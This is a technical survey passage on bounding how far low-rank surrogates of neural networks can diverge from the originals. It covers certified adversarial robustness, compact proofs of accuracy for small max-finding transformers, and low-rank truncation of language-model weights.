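Suppose the difference between two digits' matrices has eigenvalues 4, −3, 1 and −1, and a surrogate keeps the first two. Let c₁ and c₂ be the fractions of the input's squared length that lie along the two kept eigenvectors. The surrogate's gap between the two logits is (4c₁ − 3c₂)‖x‖², and its error is at most (1 − c₁ − c₂)‖x‖². Both scale with ‖x‖², so comparing them depends only on c₁ and c₂. If c₁ = 0.3 and c₂ = 0.1, the gap is 0.9‖x‖² and the error is at most 0.6‖x‖², so the network must rank the two digits in the same order as the surrogate. The order might differ if both fractions are 0.3,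 because the gap is then 0.3‖x‖² and the error could be 0.4‖x‖².

Without biases, the guarantee doesn't depend on the length of the input, so there is no need to choose a limit R on that length. Using a single R for all images would needlessly remove the guarantee for some of the shorter ones. With biases, length matters because the constant terms stay the same when an image gets dimmer.

The surrogate that keeps seven eigenvectors for the digit 5 can be off by more than half the logit's maximum possible value. If the other digits' surrogates are similar, the separate bounds require a margin larger than that maximum, so the rule could guarantee a 5 only when all nine other logits are negative. Pairwise bounds might be much tighter, as might bounds that account for how little of an actual digit lies in the discarded directions.

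### Why some inputs are always left over

A nonzero bound e on the logit error, however small, cannot guarantee agreement on every input unless the surrogate always picks the same class. As a picture of a 3 gradually changes into a picture of an 8, the surrogate's logits change continuously, so at some point two classes tie for first place. The margin is zero at that point and below 2e for inputs close to it.

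Even when the bound is too large to guarantee the same prediction, the surrogate may still agree with the network on every input. For example, a surrogate that exactly doubles each of the network's logits always picks the same class, although its logit error can be very large.

One can restrict the claim to a certified region, the set of inputs where the surrogate's margin is greater than 2e, and have the surrogate abstain elsewhere. Checking whether an input is in this region requires running the surrogate once, without running the network. Inside the region, the surrogate also repeats the network's mistakes, as a description of the network should. Brau and colleagues similarly point out that a robustness certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct.

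One can also put a lower bound on how often the surrogate and the original network agree on inputs drawn from a stated distribution. They agree on every input in the certified region, so the agreement rate is at least the probability that an input falls there. If 9,500 of 10,000 randomly drawn images are in that region, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, gives an agreement rate of at least 93% with 99% confidence. When the input domain is finite, one can count the certified inputs instead of sampling them, as Gross and colleagues did to bound the accuracy of a transformer that finds the maximum of a list of numbers.

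Someone who can run the network on the same 10,000 images could count how often the two agree and would get a number at least as high. The certificates are useful mainly because each one remains valid when the data change, whereas a measured agreement rate may not.

### The same arithmetic in certified robustness

Most experience with the margin rule comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. This research compares a network with itself on two nearby inputs rather than with a surrogate. If L is a Lipschitz bound for the logits, moving the input by a distance ε changes the logit vector by at most Lε. The prediction cannot change as long as the margin is greater than √2·Lε, so every input has a certified radius of

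margin / (√2·L).

A large margin guarantees little unless L is small. Brau and colleagues show a photograph that a ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, recognized with a margin of 10.2. Changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. For the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz bound of 1 guaranteed its prediction up to a distance of about 0.24.

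In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) built the rule into training. They chose a radius c and added √2·cL to the logit of every wrong class before calculating the loss, so training could reduce the loss only by making the margins larger or L smaller. They obtained L by combining bounds for the individual layers. On test digits, the median certified radius of a small network was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after Lipschitz-margin training.

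Much of the improvement came from a tighter bound. The calculated L was about 40 times the highest sensitivity that the researchers could find by searching in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times in the specially trained one. They also used a pairwise test. If the last layer is a matrix with one row of weights per class, the gap between two logits depends only on the difference between their rows, which may be much shorter than either row.

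The method was less successful on a 16-layer network that recognizes house numbers. The median certified radius was just above 0.029, and accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. But under actual attacks that could change the image by a distance of 0.5, the network classified 55% of images correctly, compared with 18% to 21% for networks trained with other penalties on large weights.

#### A class for abstaining

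Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, made abstention part of the network. They added an extra class whose logit is the highest value that any competitor could reach, relative to the predicted class, if the input moved by ε. In the pairwise version, this is the largest value of

logit of b + ε·K_ab

over all classes b other than the predicted class a, where K_ab is a Lipschitz bound for the gap between the two logits. If the extra class wins, the network abstains. No training image has the extra class as its label, so ordinary training penalizes abstaining as it would any wrong answer.

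For an image-recognition network with ten classes, this training reduced the global Lipschitz bound to 15.8, several orders of magnitude below that of an ordinary network. The network was correct on 77% of test images, and both correct and certified on 58%. Replacing the bound with the highest sensitivity found by searching would have raised the certified share to about 64%, so the looseness of the bound accounted for at most six of the 19 percentage points between the two results.

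*LiST* (2026) explains how to bound the share of images on which a network is both correct and robust. The certified share is a lower bound, and the share that survives actual attacks is an upper bound. One can bound a surrogate's agreement with its network in the same way, by searching for inputs on which they disagree.

#### Results since 2025

Newer networks have Lipschitz bounds of 1 by design. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, and trained networks with up to two billion parameters. The table gives their results for a radius of 36/255, equivalent to changing a single color value by 36 of its 255 steps. The first three rows are for networks with 256 million parameters, and the last is for a network with two billion.

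| Dataset | Classes | Correct | Correct and certified | Certified share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 86% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 77% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 72% |

In Hu and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the best network from 2025, BRONet, was both correct and certified on 70.6% of images. They raised their own figure to 81.7% with extra computer-generated training images and twice as many parameters.

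The most informative comparison for surrogates is between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, because both consist of small photographs of the same size. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so the network makes more mistakes there, and a smaller share of its correct answers has a large enough margin. At three times the radius, the certified share falls to 51% on CIFAR-10 and to 39% on CIFAR-100.

Interpretability researchers shouldn't expect figures like these for their surrogates. These networks were all trained to have large margins and small Lipschitz bounds, whereas a surrogate usually has to describe a network trained only for accuracy.

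#### Certificates that are wrong

An error in calculating a certificate can make it invalid. Many researchers estimate spectral norms with the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early makes the norm too small and the certified radius too large. The same mistake could make a spectral-tail bound too small.

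*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a language that lets a computer check that a program meets its specification. The certifier calculates a sound Lipschitz bound for each pair of logits in advance. Brau and colleagues report that this work uncovered exploitable errors in the program that Leino and colleagues published. In one demonstration, that program certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

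### Carrying a certificate over to a simplified network

Engineers often quantize a network (store its weights with fewer digits) or prune it before they put it to use. A robustness certificate for the original doesn't automatically apply to the smaller version. But if all logits of the two versions stay within e of each other, one can subtract the error from the margin. The simplified network's prediction is stable within the radius

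(margin − 2e) / (√2·L),

where the margin and L belong to the original. With a margin of 0.9, L = 1 and e = 0.2, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.35. The bound e must hold at every input within that radius, not only at the original image.

Transfer also works in the opposite direction. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) verify networks with special-purpose hardware that can handle only a limited number of yes-or-no variables. A pruned network needs fewer of them, so they verify the pruned version and transfer the result to the original. Let τ be the largest logit error over the region of inputs they check. If the pruned network's lead for the correct class stays above 2τ throughout the region, the original is robust there. If the lead is below −2τ somewhere, the original makes a mistake at that point.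 Otherwise, the test is inconclusive.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) builds on randomized smoothing rather than a bound on the logits. Randomized smoothing adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and takes a majority vote of the network's answers. If the winning class receives at least a share p > 1/2 of the votes, the outcome cannot change within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(p) around the image. σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

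Suppose a quantized network gives a different answer from the original on at most a fraction ζ of the noisy images. The winning class then still gets at least p − ζ of the votes, so the radius is at least σΦ⁻¹(p − ζ). With σ = 1, p = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, the guaranteed radius falls only from 1.28 to 1.23. If p − ζ isn't above one half, no guarantee transfers.

Ugare and colleagues found average values of ζ between 0.006 and 0.010 for two image classifiers, after either storing the weights as 8-bit integers or deleting the smallest 10% of them. Because ζ is a share close to zero, estimating it takes fewer samples than estimating a share near one half. Reusing the original network's certificate was therefore up to 4.1 times faster than certifying the modified network from scratch.

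The method turns the average rate of disagreement on noisy images into a guarantee for every input within a radius. This works because averaging over noise limits how fast the vote can change, for any network. The guarantee therefore covers the majority vote, not the quantized network's output on a single image. It holds only with high confidence because ζ and p are estimated from samples.

### Small margins over large vocabularies

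A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and several are often nearly as likely as the top one. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so we can calculate the required accuracy from the surrogate's predictions. If the surrogate gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05, the margin is about 2.9, and any e below 1.4 guarantees that the original network has the same top token. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is only 0.41, and e has to be below 0.2.

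The number of tokens is less of a problem in itself. A token whose logit is 10 below the top one can match it only if the error in the gap between them is at least 10, so only the closest competitors need a tight pairwise bound.

Long texts are harder to guarantee. Once the surrogate and the network choose different tokens, they continue from different texts, so certificates for the surrogate's later choices no longer apply to the network's output. Even if the rule guaranteed 99% of choices and the failures were independent, it would guarantee every token of a 100-token text only about 37% of the time.

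When the margin is too small, the bound still narrows down which tokens the network could rank first. The network's top token must have a surrogate logit within 2e of the surrogate's top logit. If e = 0.5 and the surrogate's two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20, only tokens with a surrogate probability of at least 0.11 remain, and there can be at most six of them.

All of this requires e to be around 1 or less, which is hard to prove for a deep language model. The robustness results indicate how hard. Newhouse and colleagues trained a transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 10, but it predicted only 21% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Matching the ordinary model required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, and with that bound even a margin of 100 would give a certified radius of less than 10⁻²⁶². Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified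 radii comparable to those of convolutional image classifiers.

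## A rank-one attention matrix in a transformer that finds the maximum

Useful worst-case bounds are hard to prove for large transformers, but Gross and colleagues proved some for very small ones. They trained 151 transformers, each from different random starting weights, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The training data covered less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible sequences, yet the average model answered 99.92% of all sequences correctly. They then tried 102 ways of proving a lower bound on each model's accuracy. Many of these proofs replace part of the network with a low-rank surrogate, so the results show how much of the 99.92% accuracy can still be proven after allowing for the surrogate's worst-case error.

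### How the network finds the largest number

Each network has one layer with a single attention head, the component that moves information between positions in a sequence. The network has no biases, normalization or ReLUs. It represents each input number as a 32-entry embedding vector plus a vector for the number's position. The network gives its answer at the last position, where the number is called the query token. All four numbers, including the last, serve as key tokens.

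The query-key circuit decides how much attention each key token gets. Leaving positions aside, the score of key token t for query token q is an entry of the 64 × 64 matrix

M = E Q Kᵀ Eᵀ,

divided by √32. Here E contains the embeddings, and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. (The two copies of E differ slightly, because each includes a position vector.) Softmax then exponentiates the four scores and divides by their sum, which gives four positive weights that add up to 1.

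The output-value circuit turns each key token into 64 logits, one for each possible answer, and the head averages these using the attention weights. The direct path bypasses the head and adds logits that depend only on the query token and its position.

In the trained networks, M is almost a rank-one matrix. Its first singular value averages about 7,800 and its second about 13. Its entries are therefore approximately σ₁uᵩvₜ, where uᵩ depends only on the query token and vₜ only on the key token t. The query factors uᵩ are all close to 1/8, so the query token hardly affects the scores. The key factors vₜ rise steadily with t. When a key token increases by 1, its score increases by about 1.24, so it gets e^1.24 ≈ 3.5 times as much attention. A key token that is 4 larger gets about 140 times as much.

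The output-value circuit mostly copies. A number's own logit is on average about 22 higher than the other logits it produces. Copying fails for some numbers below about 7, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of numbers that small. The direct path and the position vectors have little effect. The explanation is therefore that the head attends to the largest number and copies it to the output.

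### Assuming the worst about the rest

Researchers often test such an explanation by ablation, which means deleting the parts it leaves out, or replacing them with averages, and measuring the accuracy again. Gross and colleagues use what they call a pessimal ablation, which sets the unexplained parts to the most harmful values they could have. They count a sequence as correct only if the network would still get it right, so the count can never exceed the true number of correct answers.

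Each proof combines a mathematical argument that a certain computation never overestimates accuracy, whatever the weights are, with a run of that computation on a particular network. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by how much computation the run takes, because a good explanation should make checking every input unnecessary. They treat weights as exact real numbers in the argument and leave the effect of rounding to future work.

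Running the network on every sequence is also a proof. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

A much shorter proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average. If the network gives the right answer whenever all the smaller numbers (apart from the query token) are replaced with copies of any one of them, it also gives the right answer for the original sequence. The proof therefore only needs to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the query token and one other. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 0.953. This bound is loose partly because the proof assumes the worst order of the numbers and the worst effect of the position vectors separately.

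The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They require every number other than the largest to be at least some gap g below it, and treat all numbers below the gap as if they had the most harmful output among them. This costs little when the gap is large, since those numbers get almost no attention. Sequences that violate the gap count as wrong. If g were the same everywhere, the share of sequences that satisfy it would be about

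((65 − g)/64)⁴,

which is 83% for g = 4 and 63% for g = 8. A looser bound on the attention scores requires a larger gap, and so guarantees fewer sequences.

In one network that Gross and colleagues examined closely, the gaps the network actually needs are mostly between 1 and 5, and enforcing them excludes only 6.9% of sequences. But the sub-cubic proofs guarantee an average accuracy of only 0.702, so most of the loss must come from worst-case assumptions about things the network doesn't do.

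### Adding worst cases that cannot happen together

One such assumption arises when a proof adds two separate worst cases. Suppose the proof needs the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z), but checking every combination of x, y and z would take too much computation. In these proofs, x is the query token, y an output token and z the largest number, while f comes from the direct path and g from the attention head. Adding the minimum of f to the minimum of g gives a valid lower bound, but the two minima may occur at different values of y.

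For example, let g be −10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2. Let f be 10 when y = 1 and 0 when y = 2, plus a term that varies with x between −0.5 and 0.5. The minimum of f + g is −0.5. The minimum of f alone is −0.5 and that of g alone is −10, so the separate minima add up to −10.5.

The mean-plus-difference trick averages f over x to get a function of y alone, then moves this average into g. The new g is 0 for both values of y. The remaining part of f is its deviation from the average, which is never below −0.5. The separate minima now add up to −0.5, so the bound is exact. The trick works well here because f varies little with x, but it can make the bound worse when f varies a lot.

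The direct path varies little with the query token, so the proofs can use this trick. Without the trick, the average sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

### Softmax and the row-difference bound

To use the rank-one structure, a proof splits M into a simple part M̂ and a remainder R. For query token q, the gap between the scores of key tokens i and j (before dividing by √32) is

(M̂ᵩᵢ − M̂ᵩⱼ) + (Rᵩᵢ − Rᵩⱼ).

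The proof calculates the first bracket exactly and uses a worst-case bound for the second. Only the differences between scores in a row affect the softmax output, because adding a constant c to every score in the row multiplies every exponential by eᶜ, which cancels when softmax divides by the sum. So the relevant error is the row difference, the largest entry in a row of R minus the smallest.

The spectral norm gives one bound on the gap Rᵩᵢ − Rᵩⱼ. The gap is entry q of R times the vector with 1 in place i, −1 in place j and 0 elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so the gap is at most √2·‖R‖. The bound can be very loose. If every entry of R were 1, R would have no effect on the attention weights, but its spectral norm would be 64 and the bound about 90.

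When R is a product AB, Gross and colleagues bound its row differences without multiplying the matrices. In row r of the product, the gap between columns i and j is the sum over k of

Aᵣₖ(Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ).

Each term is at most |Aᵣₖ| times the row difference of row k of B, so the sum of these products is an upper limit on the row difference of row r of AB. This limit can be too high because it ignores cancellation between terms. For example, if a row of A is (1, −1) and both rows of B are (0, 1), the corresponding row of AB is (0, 0), which has a row difference of 0, but the limit is 2.

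The same bound works for the direct path, because adding a constant to all 64 logits doesn't change which one is highest.

### What the proofs guarantee

The table shows average bounds over the 151 networks and approximate numbers of arithmetic operations.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2 million |
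| Low-rank query-key matrix | 0.675 | 4 million |
| Low-rank query-key matrix, plain SVD | 0.284 | 4 million |
| Low-rank direct path | 0.633 | 2 million |
| Low-rank direct path, plain SVD | 0.000003 | 2 million |

Replacing M with a low-rank surrogate lowers the guarantee by less than three percentage points when the proof bounds the remainder well. With plain SVD, the guarantee drops to 0.284. The row-difference bound probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since the plain version also seems to omit the mean-plus-difference trick.

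For the direct path, plain SVD guarantees the correct output on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These presumably repeat one number four times, a case the proof handles separately. The true effect of the direct path is small, so the bound is nearly vacuous because of the proof method, not the network.

At this model size, the low-rank proofs require no less computation than the sub-cubic one. They would save work on the query-key circuit if the vocabulary were much larger than the embedding dimension. But the researchers found no similar shortcut for the output-value circuit, so that circuit remains the bottleneck for the whole proof. They understood that it copies numbers, but not how its low-rank matrices do so.

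The guarantees are better for networks where M is closer to rank one. For proofs that bound the remainder with the spectral norm, the fitted trend is

guaranteed share of true accuracy ≈ 0.44 + 0.0002 · σ₁/σ₂,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the first two singular values of M. At the average ratio of about 620 this gives 0.56, and raising the ratio by 100 adds two percentage points. The ratio explains 41% of the variation between networks. That supports the idea that a more faithful surrogate permits a tighter bound, but other differences between the networks clearly matter too.

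Across different kinds of proof, the relation reverses, and proofs that use more of the explanation give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A shorter proof discards more of the network, and even a good explanation recovers only part of what was discarded.

A short proof can be worth a looser bound when inputs are longer. The researchers also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and still guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

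### Truncating a product one matrix at a time

The surrogate for M is accurate because it approximates the finished product. One could also truncate E, Q and K separately, which avoids multiplying them out. For two matrices A and B with truncated versions Â and B̂, the error is

AB − ÂB̂ = (A − Â)B + Â(B − B̂).

Truncating a singular value decomposition never increases the spectral norm, so ‖Â‖ ≤ ‖A‖. Repeating the same step for n matrices gives

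‖error‖ ≤ ‖A₁‖ · … · ‖Aₙ‖ · (r₁ + … + rₙ),

where rᵢ is the largest discarded singular value of Aᵢ divided by its largest singular value. The relative errors add up, but they multiply the product of the norms, which may be much larger than the norm of the product.

If A and B are both diagonal with entries 10 and 1, and the surrogate keeps only the 10 in each, the bound is 100 · (0.1 + 0.1) = 20. The actual error is 1, because AB has diagonal entries 100 and 1 and the surrogate has 100 and 0. Swapping the entries of B leaves the singular values and the bound unchanged, but AB then has entries 10 and 10 while the truncated matrices multiply to zero, so the error is 10. A bound that uses only singular values must cover both cases. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, truncating AB itself to the same rank never gives a larger error in spectral norm.

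Gross and colleagues avoid part of this problem. They split each of the two embedding matrices into two rank-one pieces and a remainder, and Q and K each into one rank-one piece and a remainder. Multiplying everything out gives 3 · 3 · 2 · 2 = 36 products. 35 of them contain a rank-one piece, so computing them exactly takes little compute. Only the product of the four remainders needs a bound.

The table compares several bounds on the row difference of this last product for one network. The right-hand column shows each bound divided by 7, which is how much the score (before dividing by √32) rises from one number to the next.

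| Method | Row difference | Steps between numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out and measure | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row-difference bound on two factors | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Spectral norm of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Product of four spectral norms | 43 | 6 |
| Row-difference bound applied repeatedly | 97 | 14 |
| Product of four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 390 |

Numbers in the vocabulary are at most 63 steps apart. With an error limit of 390 steps, a proof can't rule out that the network attends more to 0 than to 63, so the bound is useless. A limit of 14 steps still permits proofs with an average guarantee of 0.316, about what the gap formula predicts if the network needs a gap of about 3 and the error limit adds 14.

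Frobenius norms are attractive because they take little compute. For these remainders they are only 2.5 to 3 times the spectral norms, but these ratios multiply across the four matrices and make the bound more than 60 times larger. In the main text, Gross and colleagues say that truncating the matrices separately leads to a trivial bound. In the appendix, they specify that the bound from separate spectral norms is large but "still usable", and that only the bound from separate Frobenius norms is unusable.

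### Errors without structure

The four remainders look like random noise, with entries close to a normal distribution. Their errors mostly cancel when the matrices are multiplied, but Gross and colleagues know of no short argument that proves this. Multiplying the matrices out would confirm it, but a compact proof is supposed to avoid that computation. They call this the problem of compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle to proofs for larger networks. They suspect that in many networks there is no short, understandable reason why small errors don't build up.

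The researchers suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical behavior. When they replaced the entries of the four remainders with random values of similar size, the average row difference was 1.31. This is much closer to the true 1.85 than the 43 from separate spectral norms, but it is about four standard deviations too low, so the real remainders have some structure. The errors are larger for larger numbers. The researchers suggest that training tolerates this because a large maximum is usually further from the runner-up.

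### Follow-up proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the approach to networks that combine two permutations of five objects into one. The 120 permutations form 14,400 input pairs. They built an idealized network from their explanation, with weights that follow an exact symmetry, so running it on one pair determines its margin on every pair. The proof then counts the pairs for which this margin exceeds a bound on the logit error between the idealized and real networks.

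This guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 trained networks, in about a third of the time brute force takes. For roughly half of the networks, the guarantee was 0%. Many of these deviated from the explanation, for example by lacking some of the neurons the symmetry requires. An earlier explanation of the same task gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, even though its proponents' intervention tests had seemed to support it.

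*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a philosophical account of interpretability, recommends compact proofs because they favor accurate, simple explanations. But Wu and colleagues caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since a better proof might use the same explanation with less pessimistic assumptions.

Both proofs required researchers to work out by hand how to use an explanation. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), co-authored by Gross, outlines an automatic method. It starts from a crosscoder, a separately trained model that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one shared list of features. At each neuron, the proof keeps the strongest feature and treats the others as error. In a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the strongest feature made up on average only 30% of the total feature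 strength at a neuron. Adding a training penalty raised this share to 80% but increased the crosscoder's reconstruction error by about 20%. The resulting bounds are informative for individual layers of neurons but vacuous for the whole model.

Other recent methods make narrower claims. *BlockCert* (2025) combines errors for the parts of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, into one overall bound, but it measures those errors on sample prompts and claims no guarantee for all inputs. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) translates small circuits into logical formulas. An automated solver can then prove that a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple program on every input in a declared set, or find a counterexample. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies statements about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, for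 all small perturbations of a single input.

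## Low-rank weights in language models

In the max-finding transformers, the largest singular value of the query-key matrix was about 600 times the second, so a rank-one surrogate had a small worst-case error. In pretrained language models, the singular values decay much more slowly. *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention* (Lee, 2026) calculates the singular values of the query-key matrix for every attention head in five models. The table gives medians over the heads. A singular value's share of the variance is its square divided by the sum of all the squares.

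| Model | Nonzero singular values | Share of the largest | Share of the 40 largest | Number needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 5% | 81% | 49 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 6% | 92% | 38 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 4% | 66% | 75 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 4% | 70% | 70 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 4% | 72% | 66 |

These shares limit how small the later singular values can be. In GPT-2, the last 24 singular values hold 19% of the variance, an average of 0.8% each. The 41st is the largest of these, so its share is at least 0.8%, compared with 5% for the first. Each share is proportional to the square of its singular value, so σ₄₁ is at least 40% of σ₁. For the other four models, the same calculation gives lower bounds between 24% and 31%. A surrogate that keeps 40 components can therefore be wrong by at least about a quarter of the largest score the matrix can produce.

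### Why a large share of the variance is not enough

Researchers often choose a rank that keeps 90% or 99% of the variance. Since variance is a sum of squares, the discarded part still has 32% or 10% of the original matrix's Frobenius norm, respectively. *VeFA* (2025) reports that roughly the top two-thirds of singular directions hold over 99% of the variance in weight matrices of GPT-2 Medium and RoBERTa-base, so reaching a 10% error in those matrices means keeping most of these directions. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that surrogates of small transformers that had learned algorithms performed at chance level even when they kept about 88% of the variance.

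Part of the long tail is left over from the random weights at the start of training. The Marchenko–Pastur law implies that the singular values of a large, square random matrix spread from zero to a maximum. Keeping the largest 39% leaves a spectral tail (the largest discarded singular value) of half the maximum, and reducing it to a tenth requires keeping 87%.

*Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared this law with the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama-3.1-8B. Query matrices had singular values well above the maximum predicted for random matrices, which suggests that training had changed them considerably. The attention-output matrices, which carry the heads' results back to the model's main vector, stayed close to the random prediction.

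Small singular values can also matter more than their size suggests. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth of the singular values in Pythia's feedforward layers did more damage than removing some of the intermediate tenths. They also fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the smallest tenth before fine-tuning made little difference to the final accuracy, but removing it afterwards lowered accuracy sharply. A direction with a small singular value can be important if inputs are large in that direction, or if later layers amplify the result.

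### Weighting the error by the data

Let W′ be a surrogate for the matrix W, and let E = W − W′ be its error. Plain truncation minimizes the spectral norm ‖E‖ among all surrogates of rank k, and treats every input direction alike. Most recent compression methods for language models instead minimize the mean squared error on sample text. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the sample inputs x, called their second-moment matrix. Then

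mean of ‖Ex‖² = trace(ECEᵀ) = ‖EC^(1/2)‖_F²,

where C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, give the best surrogate of rank k: truncate WC^(1/2) instead of W, then multiply the result by C^(−1/2) on the right. This requires C to be invertible.

The same surrogate also has the smallest possible worst-case error over an ellipsoid. Write each input as x = C^(1/2)z. Then ‖z‖² = xᵀC⁻¹x, so the ellipsoid of inputs with xᵀC⁻¹x ≤ r² corresponds to the ball ‖z‖ ≤ r. Since Ex = EC^(1/2)z, the worst-case error over the ellipsoid is exactly

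r · ‖EC^(1/2)‖ = r · τₖ₊₁,

where τₖ₊₁ is the largest singular value of WC^(1/2) that the truncation discards. Truncation minimizes the spectral norm as well as the Frobenius norm, so one surrogate is best for both the average and the ellipsoid.

The ellipsoid must be fairly large to cover the data. Over the sample inputs, xᵀC⁻¹x averages n, the number of entries in x, so by Markov's inequality at most a fraction n/r² of the samples lie outside the ellipsoid. For n = 4,096, choosing r = 640 guarantees that it contains at least 99% of them. The bound is then 640τₖ₊₁, which is at least ten times the root-mean-square error, since that error is at most √(n − k) · τₖ₊₁ and therefore less than 64τₖ₊₁.

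#### A small bound on an ellipse and a large one on a disk

Suppose a layer computes (x₁, 5x₂) from uncorrelated inputs x₁ and x₂, whose root-mean-square sizes are 10 and 0.1 respectively. C is then diagonal with entries 100 and 0.01, and WC^(1/2) is diagonal with entries 10 and 0.5. Plain truncation to rank one keeps x₂, because 5 is larger than 1, whereas data-weighted truncation keeps x₁, because 10 is larger than 0.5.

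For r = 2, the ellipsoid is an ellipse that extends to 20 along x₁ and to 0.2 along x₂. The smallest disk around it has radius 20.

| Surrogate | Root-mean-square error | Worst case on the ellipse | Worst case on the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain: (0, 5x₂) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Data-weighted: (x₁, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |

The data-weighted surrogate's bound is 100 times larger on the disk, because x₂ can reach 20 there. If the inputs are Gaussian, 86% of them fall inside the ellipse, where the error is at most 1.

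Outside the ellipse, that limit no longer holds. The input (0, 3) is shorter than a typical input, but the layer outputs (0, 15) and the surrogate outputs zero. A limit on length would not exclude this input without also excluding most of the data. However, xᵀC⁻¹x is 900 here, which shows that the input is unusual. For any single input, the error is at most

τₖ₊₁ · √(xᵀC⁻¹x).

In the example, this limit is 0.5 · 30 = 15, which equals the actual error. One can calculate the limit for each new input and reject the surrogate's answer when the limit is too large.

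How much the ellipsoid helps depends on how uneven the activations are. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured their effective rank, roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variation, in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank was about 60% of the dimension for attention outputs and about 90% for the outputs of the feedforward layer and for the model's main vector, so an ellipsoid around activations from many texts is far from flat.

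Activations from a single text vary in fewer directions. Lee ran 256-token passages from five books through the models and found that 2 to 11 components captured 90% of the variance in the attention scores. But the important directions change with the text, so no fixed surrogate can use them for every input.

Even for a single text, using only a few components can cause large errors in the attention weights. With ten components, the attention weights for a token changed by a total of 0.31 to 0.46 on average, depending on the model. For the worst token in the text, the change was 0.90 to 1.31. These figures are medians over heads and texts, so some heads did worse. The largest possible change is 2, which would mean that all the attention had moved to other tokens.

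### What truncation does to a language model

Compression researchers usually report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 6 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Sinha and Fleuret compared both kinds of truncation on LLaMA-7B, which has a perplexity of 5.68 on Wikipedia text.

| Parameters kept | Rank of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Plain truncation | Data-weighted truncation |
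|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,638 | about 20,000 | 7.89 |
| 60% | 1,229 | about 500,000 | 13.11 |

The ranks in the table follow from a formula in *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026): storing an m × n matrix at rank r takes r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix, saving only 20% of the parameters therefore means discarding 60% of the singular values. If the matrix were random, the largest discarded value would be about half the largest singular value.

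Plain truncation gave LLaMA a perplexity of 500,000, which is worse than guessing uniformly among its 32,000 tokens. From the first few layers on, the compressed layers' outputs were nearly perpendicular to the original outputs. Plain truncation minimizes each matrix's worst-case error over a ball of inputs at a given rank, but that error was still too large to preserve the model's behavior.

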